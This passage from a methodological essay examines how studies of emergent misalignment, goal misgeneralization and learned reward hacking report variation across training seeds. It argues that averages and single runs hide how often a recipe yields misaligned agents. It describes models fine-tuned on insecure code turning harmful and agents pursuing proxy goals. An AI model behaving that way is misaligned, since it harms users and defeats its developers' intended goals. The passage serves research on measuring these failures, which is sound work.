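The nearest thing to an unintended goal in these populations is emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow fine-tuning task to unrelated conversations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* measured it in 12 open models with two seeds each. For each seed, the researchers fine-tuned one copy on insecure code and one on secure code. Both copies then completed 240 sentences three times each, and another language model scored the 720 completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect is the difference between the two copies' average scores. Five models had a significant effect for at least one seed:

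| Model | Effect, seed 100 | Effect, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The paper calls the last three models inconsistent, but a significant result for one seed and a non-significant one for the other doesn't show that the seeds differ. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the reported significance levels imply standard errors of at least 0.68 and 0.89, assuming ordinary two-sided tests. If the two estimates are independent, the gap of 0.95 between the seeds has a standard error of at least 1.1, so random variation in the completions could easily explain it. The significance tests compare each effect with sampling noise and don't estimate the variance between seeds.

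Seed 200 also produced the larger effect in all five models. If the seed number made no difference, the same seed would have the larger effect in all five one time in 16, so this may be a coincidence. It could also have a cause, for example that the seed fixed the same order of training examples for every model, and a larger experiment could test this.

Two runs are far too few to estimate a rate precisely. If one of two runs shows the behaviour, the exact 95% interval for the adoption rate is 1% to 99%, and if both do, it is 16% to 100%. So even a model that shows the effect with both seeds might lack it in most runs. When the behaviour appears can also vary. In Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without a significant effect came at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other, out of about 40 steps.

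Too few questions can also create apparent differences between runs. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the training data better and yet behaved better on other questions, which might mean that it had found a different solution. The largest such advantage in behaviour shrank steadily as they increased the number of evaluation questions from 24 to 1,414, with 50 or 100 answers to each. The runs differed in their schedule and not just their seed, so the result doesn't estimate variation between seeds. But it suggests that picking out the largest gap among many runs compared on two dozen questions will mostly find noise.

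The overall rate also depends on the choice of questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that the original study of emergent misalignment found it in 20% of answers to eight questions its authors selected afterwards, and in 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The training data can matter just as much. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the fine-tuning examples, so two laboratories that disagree may have unknowingly used different kinds of examples.

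Measuring the seed's effect properly would take perhaps 20 or more fine-tuning runs of one model on identical data, with several hundred questions for each run. Researchers could then subtract sampling noise, as with maze agents. The same design would work for learned reward hacking, with each run measured by the share of its attempts that exploit the scoring.

### What runs from one base model leave out

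None of these experiments measured an agent's goals directly, and they also differ in how much of training they repeated:

| Study and outcome | Kind of outcome | Runs per recipe | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues, word-overlap shortcut | learned rule | 100 | one pretrained network |
| D'Amour and colleagues, language stress tests | mostly learned rules | 100 | five pretrained networks |
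| D'Amour and colleagues, ImageNet from scratch | skill | 50 | new in each run |
| Zhao and colleagues, addition | skill | 200 | new in each run |
| Zhao and colleagues, questions | learned rule | 80 | new in each run |
| van der Wal and colleagues, multiple-choice accuracy | skill | 10 | new in each run |
| Le and Cao, certified robustness | provable property | 10 | new in each run |
| *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, harmful completions | unwanted behaviour | 2 | one pretrained network per model |

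Runs that start from one pretrained network share whatever that network's own seed contributed. The formula for effective sample size shows what this costs, with pretrained networks in place of agents and fine-tuning runs in place of episodes. If the pretraining seed accounts for 16% of the variance, as D'Amour and colleagues' figures suggest for HANS, then 100 fine-tunings of one network estimate the mean over all possible pretrained networks only as precisely as

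100/(1 + 99 × 0.16) ≈ 6

independent runs would. Twenty fine-tunings of each of five networks are worth about 25.

Using only fine-tunings of a single network distorts the spread of scores less than the mean. On HANS, these fine-tunings would still show 84% of the variance, but their scores might all be too high or all be too low. For spelling errors, where the pretraining seed accounts for about 55% of the variance, they would show less than half of it.

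Whether this is a problem depends on which population matters. A company that will fine-tune the same released model again needs the rate for that model, which repeated fine-tuning can estimate. Someone who wants to know whether a kind of training tends to produce a bad goal needs to test several base models, because a model's earlier training can change the result. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the mixture of pretraining data for small models and then trained them to misbehave on a single task. When the task was easy, the misbehaviour spread to other domains in about 15% to 18% of cases for every mixture, but when it was hard, the spread depended on the mixture. The study varied the pretraining data rather than the random seed, but it shows that pretraining can affect how far a fine-tuned behaviour spreads, and that the effect differs between behaviours.

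Maze agents start from random weights, so changing the seed varies all of their training. Agents fine-tuned from one pretrained language model share their starting weights, as the copies of BERT do. An experiment on their goals would need to repeat both pretraining and fine-tuning, or limit its conclusions to that base model.

The numbers don't transfer to agents, because an agent produces its own training data. That data could either strengthen a small initial preference or expose the agent to situations that correct it. The results from the question-forming networks show that the random seed can determine which of two rules a network learns when the training examples fit both, but they don't measure how often the seed would determine which of two goals an agent learns.

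## How deep reinforcement learning papers report variation between seeds

Readers who want to know how much agents trained with the same recipe vary usually have only a published paper to go by. They can calculate the adoption rate and the between-agent variance if the paper lists each agent's result, but an average alone is consistent with many different populations of agents. Deep reinforcement learning researchers have argued about how to report variation between seeds since at least 2017, but mostly for performance, and some of the standard advice is wrong for learned goals.

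### Two groups of five identical runs

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, used TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, to train ten agents on the running task Half-Cheetah, changing only the random seed between runs. They divided the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average score over training. A t-test averaged over training gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, and the curves lay so far apart that anyone who thought they came from two different algorithms would have concluded that one was clearly better.

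The p-value of 0.0016 is hard to take literally. It corresponds to a chance of 1 in 625, but ten runs can form two groups of five in only 126 ways, so even the most lopsided split, with the five best runs in one group, has a 1 in 126 chance of arising at random. Sorting the runs also makes a significant result easy to get. Ten scores drawn from a single normal distribution, then divided into an upper five and a lower five, typically give a t of about 4 and a p of about 0.003. The example therefore shows that five runs can mislead, but not how often they do. The repeated random splits that Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer made later are better evidence of how often this happens.

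Henderson and colleagues also criticized papers that averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best few of a larger number. For learned goals, the bias from reporting only the best runs depends on how they are ranked. Suppose 30% of a recipe's agents pursue the proxy goal, and a researcher trains ten and reports three. If both goals earn the same reward in training, picking the three agents with the highest training reward is effectively random and doesn't bias the estimated adoption rate. If the researcher instead picks the three with the highest reward in tests that distinguish the goals, all three will pursue the intended goal in 99.8% of such experiments.

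### Averages that drop the extremes

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues proposed interval estimates, the interquartile mean and performance profiles as better ways to report performance from a small number of runs. These tools differ a lot in how useful they are for studying goals.

The interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. This makes sense for performance, because one run that crashed or got lucky can no longer distort the average. But an unusual run may be exactly what a study of goals is looking for. Suppose 4 of 20 agents always go for the proxy and the other 16 never do. The ordinary mean is 0.2. The interquartile mean is 0, because all four proxy-chasers fall into the discarded top quarter. In general, if a share p of the agents score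 1 and the rest score 0,

interquartile mean = 0 for p up to 0.25, 2p − 0.5 for p from 0.25 to 0.75, and 1 above that.

A training recipe that gives a quarter of its agents the wrong goal would look the same as one that never does. The median is worse, because it hides any goal that fewer than half of the agents have.

A performance profile shows the share of runs that score above τ, for every value of τ. If the scores measure preference instead of performance, the profile shows the adoption rate at every threshold. For the split recipe, the curve would stay at 100% up to 0.2, drop to 50%, stay there up to 0.8, and then drop to zero. For a graded population, the curve would slope down instead of having a flat stretch.

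Interval estimates help, but if five agents all score 0, a bootstrap interval for their mean has zero width, as does the Wald interval for an observed adoption rate of 0.

### What a plain mean rules out

An ordinary mean does put limits on the adoption rate. Let A be the share of the tested agents that score at least 0.5. Their mean score μ is lowest, at 0.5A, if those agents score exactly 0.5 and the others 0. It is highest, just under A + 0.5(1 − A), if those agents score 1 and the others almost 0.5. Solving both for A gives

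2μ − 1 ≤ A ≤ 2μ,

and of course A can't leave the range from 0 to 1. With a mean of 0.05, at most 10% of the agents can score 0.5 or more. With a mean of 0.5, the share could be anything from none to all. An average is therefore quite informative when it is close to either end of the scale and nearly useless in the middle. (The limits apply to the agents in the experiment. The population adds its own uncertainty.)

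### An unstated number of seeds

Langosco and colleagues write that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across multiple random seeds, but they don't say how many. If every agent misgeneralized, the exact 95% interval for the adoption rate starts at 16% with two agents and at 69% with ten. A reader who doesn't know the number has to assume there were only two, and so can only rule out rates below 16%. The paper also gives no threshold for "consistent", so it's unclear how weak a preference would have counted as an exception.

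The paper's figure of 89% for the yellow gem corresponds to 91 of 102 episodes, with a 95% Wilson interval of 82% to 94%. This interval accounts for randomness in the mazes and in the agent's actions. If a single agent played all the episodes, as the paper's description suggests, the interval applies only to that agent's preference score, and an agent trained from another seed could score far outside it.

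If several agents shared the 102 episodes, the mean of 0.89 would be better evidence about the recipe, but the interval would be too narrow. Assuming each agent played the same number of episodes, that mean implies that at least 78% of the agents chose the gem at least half the time. But if there were five agents and the intraclass correlation was 0.36, as in the split recipe, the 102 episodes would give only as much information as about 13 independent ones, and the interval should be nearly three times as wide.

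Other sample sizes in the paper also count cases or images rather than training runs. The agent passed through the permeable wall in 114 of 114 cases, which puts its true rate above about 97%. The researchers measured the critic's value estimates on 950 images from CoinRun levels and computed bootstrap intervals over the images. Both results are precise for the networks the researchers tested.

None of this undermines the paper's main claim. Langosco and colleagues set out to give the first demonstrations that deep reinforcement learning agents can misgeneralize their goals, and one competent agent with the wrong goal is enough to show this. The problem arises when readers treat 89% as the rate at which the training recipe produces colour-seeking agents.

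### When a seed isn't a training run

Shah and colleagues report numbers more explicitly, but "seed" doesn't mean the same thing in every experiment, so readers need to read their appendix closely.

For CoinRun, ten agents were trained for each range of coin positions, and each was tested in 1,000 episodes. The agent tested from each run was the checkpoint with the highest mean reward during training. This selection could favour agents that pursued the coin when its position varied in training, but not when the coin was always at the end of the level, because running to the end then earned just as much. Agents taken from the last step of training, without this selection, might therefore behave differently.

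They report only the average reward over the ten agents, but one of their controls makes that average more informative. Agents trained with the coin at the end earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible. Suppose a share a of the agents sought the coin and always got it, while the others hit it by accident with probability b. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, so making it invisible would lower the average from 10[a + (1 − a)b] to 10b, a loss of

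10a(1 − b).

If b is 0.4, one coin-seeker among ten agents would account for a loss of 0.6 points. A loss that small might still be described as "almost the same", but several coin-seekers would have produced an obvious gap unless other agents avoided the coin and cancelled it out. By the exact interval, the adoption rate is at least 69% if all ten agents ignored the coin, and at least 55% if nine did.

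Langosco and colleagues found a slightly different result in their own version, where agents missed the coin less often than the invisible-coin baseline predicted. If their figure averages several agents, either all of them had a slight tendency to seek the coin or one of them sought it consistently. Separate results for each agent would show which of these happened.

Shah and colleagues trained agents in a gridworld with apples, shields and monsters, ten on episodes of 25 steps, ten on 100 steps and ten on 200. They discarded the best and the worst performer in each group, tested the remaining eight in 100 long episodes each, and plotted the averages. The agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes, and they place the 25-step agents' goal in the middle of a spectrum between the intended goal and complete misgeneralization.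 An average in the middle could result from every agent being half misgeneralized, or from some agents always preferring shields while others had learned the intended goal.

Discarding two runs out of ten can also remove an agent with an unusual goal. The chance of this is 20% if the goal doesn't affect the agent's performance, and if it does, the agent will probably be discarded.

The plots have 95% bootstrap bands, but the paper doesn't specify whether the bootstrap resampled agents or episodes. If it resampled episodes, treating all 800 as independent, the bands would be about six times too narrow with an intraclass correlation of 0.36.

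The experiment with the most seeds in Shah and colleagues' paper tested a single agent. Other researchers had trained this agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When Shah and colleagues paired it with a partner that went in the wrong order, it kept following despite losing reward. They tested each pairing with 100 random seeds, which generated the test worlds. The intervals therefore show how reliably this agent follows a bad partner across worlds, but not whether a retrained agent would do the same. Their arithmetic experiment has the same limitation, because they gave one language model 100 random prompts for each number of unknown variables.

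In a fifth experiment, agents chopped down all the trees in a gridworld before they learned to let them regrow. The paper shows one randomly chosen run and reports that runs with other seeds behaved the same way. Choosing at random at least avoids selecting a run for being dramatic.

Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples provide little evidence about how likely it is. They ask for systematic work on that question.

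### A mean with a standard error

Abdel Sadek and colleagues present their main results as curves of average return on 256 distinguishing levels, plotted against the share of distinguishing levels in training. Low return means the agents mostly failed to reach the cheese. Each point is a mean over N seeds, with a shaded band of one standard error. For the corner maze, N is 8, according to the caption of another figure, which shows the "first of 8 seeds".

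A reader who knows the number of agents, N, can convert the standard error shown by the band into other statistics. For N = 8, multiplying the standard error by √8 gives the standard deviation between the agents' scores. Multiplying it by 2.36 gives the half-width of a 95% interval for the mean, assuming roughly normal scores, so the shaded bands are much narrower than the 95% interval many readers will take them for.

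The standard error can also distinguish some populations that have the same mean. If the return is scaled so that 0 means never reaching the cheese and 1 is the best possible result, eight agents that all score 0.5 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard error of 0. If four score 0 and four score 1, the mean is still 0.5, but the standard error is 0.19, the largest value possible with eight runs and this mean. A plotted band close to that maximum would strongly suggest that the runs had split into two extreme groups.

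Between these extremes, the mean and standard error together still don't determine how many agents learned the intended goal:

| Scores of eight agents (invented) | Mean | Standard error | Agents that score at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| two at 0.15, six at 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 6 |
| four at 0.30, four at 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 4 |
| six at 0.38, two at 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 2 |

All three groups would produce the same point and the same band on the plot. This matters mainly where the published curves rise, because a mean near zero or near the maximum leaves little room for exceptions. As distinguishing levels become more common in training, each agent might gradually learn to reach the cheese in more mazes, or a growing share of agents might learn to reach it in every maze. Zhao and colleagues found the second pattern in networks learning to add long numbers, and could see it only in the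 results of individual runs.

Low return could also come from agents that can't navigate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues address this by showing that the agents still earned high return on ordinary levels, and would have earned high reward on distinguishing levels if scored on the proxy goal. Both results are also averages, so they show that the agents were competent as a group but not that every agent was.

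The figure shows results for the first of eight seeds. The researchers placed this agent in 122 versions of a maze that differed only in the cheese's position, and coloured each square by the return the agent earned when the cheese was there. The map shows where the agent finds the cheese and where it doesn't, which an average could not show. Using the first seed rather than picking a favourite was a sound choice. Maps of all eight agents would also have shown whether they fail in the same places, which would separate the effect of the level from each agent's own peculiarities.

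### One run for each recipe

Brown and Young acknowledge that using one seed per recipe is a limitation, but argue that the symmetries among their 298 agents partly make up for it.

The argument is sound for general trends. Suppose that accidents of training shift each agent's preference by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaged over 12 independently trained agents with different targets, the shift has a standard deviation of about 0.06, the same as over 12 seeds of one recipe. Many recipes with one run each can therefore support a claim such as "shape matters more than colour", and that claim applies more broadly than one about a single recipe. Brown and Young also fitted their model to some recipes and predicted the preferences of agents from others, which couldn't have worked if chance decided most of what an agent learns.

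The argument doesn't extend to a single recipe. The agent trained on a red diamond came to prefer red objects over diamonds. Perhaps every agent from that recipe would, or perhaps 60% would and the other 40% would care more about shape. Either population could easily have produced the only agent trained with that recipe, and averaging its result with those of agents trained on crosses and rings doesn't help to decide between the two possibilities.

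Brown and Young have published their data, so a researcher could test the symmetries by pairing each agent that trained on a red target with its blue counterpart, swapping the colours in the tests too. The agents that trained without distractors include four such pairs with a single target, one for each shape, and another 16 pairs that trained on a red or blue target and then on a black one. Half the average squared difference within pairs would estimate the between-agent variance, plus any real difference between red and blue.

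Those 20 pairs are not fully independent. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one target each, then copied every agent and trained the copies on eight different second targets. All 108 agents without distractors therefore come from 12 initial runs, and each initial run affected nine agents. If the red-cross run happened to produce an odd preference, its eight descendants may have inherited it, and the oddity would look like a regular effect of training on red crosses. This is a real risk because Brown and Young also found that values from the first stage persist through the second. The 16 two-stage pairs come from the same four pairs of initial runs as the other four.

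The researchers also skipped blue second targets because they expected these to repeat the results for red ones. This was efficient for studying recipes, but it left out 48 agents that would each have nearly repeated an existing one. Comparing these pairs could have tested the symmetry between red and blue that the argument relies on.

### Reporting practice compared

The table sets these experiments beside the one by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who plotted every agent as a dot.

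| Experiment | Runs per recipe | Test episodes per agent | What the paper shows | Results for single agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues, gem or line | "multiple" | 102 if one agent played them all | one percentage | unclear whether 89% is one |
| Shah and colleagues, CoinRun | 10 | 1,000 | mean reward | no |
| Shah and colleagues, monsters | 10, with 8 kept | 100 | mean and 95% bootstrap band | no |
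| Shah and colleagues, trees | one shown, others described | continuous training | curves over training | one run |
| Shah and colleagues, following a partner | 1 | 100 per partner | mean and 95% bootstrap interval | one agent |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, corner maze | 8 | 256 levels | mean and one standard error | map for one agent |
| Brown and Young | 1 | 27,600 | choice frequencies and fitted scores | yes, in published data |
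| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | 100 or 512 | 1,000 per pair of objects | scatter plots | yes, as dots |

The two studies that report results for every agent complement each other, since one has many runs of a few recipes and the other has one run of each of many recipes. Papers with around ten runs per recipe could have reported at least a rough adoption rate, but they reported averages instead. Their data probably still exist, and a supplementary file with one row per agent would be enough to calculate the adoption rate.

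### What a report needs to contain

Readers need the scores of individual agents to calculate both the adoption rate and the variance. They can calculate the variance from the mean, the standard error and the number of runs, but not the adoption rate. A count of agents above a threshold gives only the adoption rate at that threshold.

Listing each agent's score takes very little space. Suppose eight agents each play 256 distinguishing levels and pursue the proxy in 3, 5, 8, 11, 240, 244, 249 and 251 of them. From these counts, a reader can calculate that the mean score is 0.49 and the standard deviation between agents is 0.50. Four of the eight agents have the proxy goal at any threshold between 5% and 93%, and the exact 95% interval for the adoption rate is 16% to 84%. The list also clearly shows two groups, which are harder to see from a mean of 0.49 and a standard error of 0.18.

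The gaps in the papers above suggest what else belongs next to the scores:

- how many runs the researchers started, how many they left out, and by what rule;
- what changed from run to run, and whether any runs share earlier training;
- which checkpoint they tested, and how they chose it;
- how often each agent reached neither object, and how it did on a capability check;
- whether the agents all played the same levels, and whether they sampled their actions or acted greedily;
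- for every interval, whether it covers new episodes, new agents or both.

The last item would have prevented most of the ambiguities in the table. A phrase like "95% interval over training runs" takes five words.

### Whether more runs are affordable

The obvious objection to running each experiment ten times is the compute required. Langosco and colleagues needed about 30 GPU hours per run, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek put a run of the original maze at about 40. At 30 hours each, ten runs of one experiment would take 300 GPU hours, or 12.5 days on one GPU, and ten runs of each of the four main experiments in Langosco and colleagues' paper would take 50 days. A laboratory with eight GPUs could do all of it in about a week, but that is a serious expense for a small group without much funding. If all ten agents agreed, training ten more that also agreed would raise the lower limit for the adoption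 rate only from 69% to 83%.

This is a fair reason to train few agents, but not to omit how many were trained or report only their average result, since reporting the number and the individual results takes no extra training.

Researchers can also use the same budget to train agents at a range of settings. Langosco and colleagues did this with CoinRun agents, varying the share of randomly placed coins, and with maze agents, varying the size of the region where the cheese was placed. Such a sweep shows how the setting affects the learned goal, and if the effect is smooth, the scatter of single runs around the curve gives some idea of the variation between seeds. But a sweep with one run per setting can't reveal whether the same setting produces two kinds of agent. Moving part of the budget to repeated runs at one setting, preferably where the curve is steepest, would make the whole sweep easier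 to interpret.

Smaller environments reduce the compute needed much further. Each CoinRun run by Langosco and colleagues took 200 million steps. Brown and Young used 3 million steps per target and trained copies of existing agents, so all 108 agents without distractors took 324 million steps in total. That is fewer than two of the CoinRun runs, though a step takes different amounts of compute in different environments. A rate measured in a small maze also may not hold in a larger one. For questions about how goals vary in principle, however, a hundred small runs will usually be more informative than two large ones.

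Laboratories could also share the work by publishing the results of individual runs of the same training recipe and pooling them. This works only if the recipes are identical, down to the code. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of TRPO on Half-Cheetah with networks of the same size, five runs each and default settings wherever possible. The average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205, with standard errors of 140, 317 and 256. Someone who pooled those 15 runs would have found a large spread between agents and attributed it to the seed, although it came mostly from the software.
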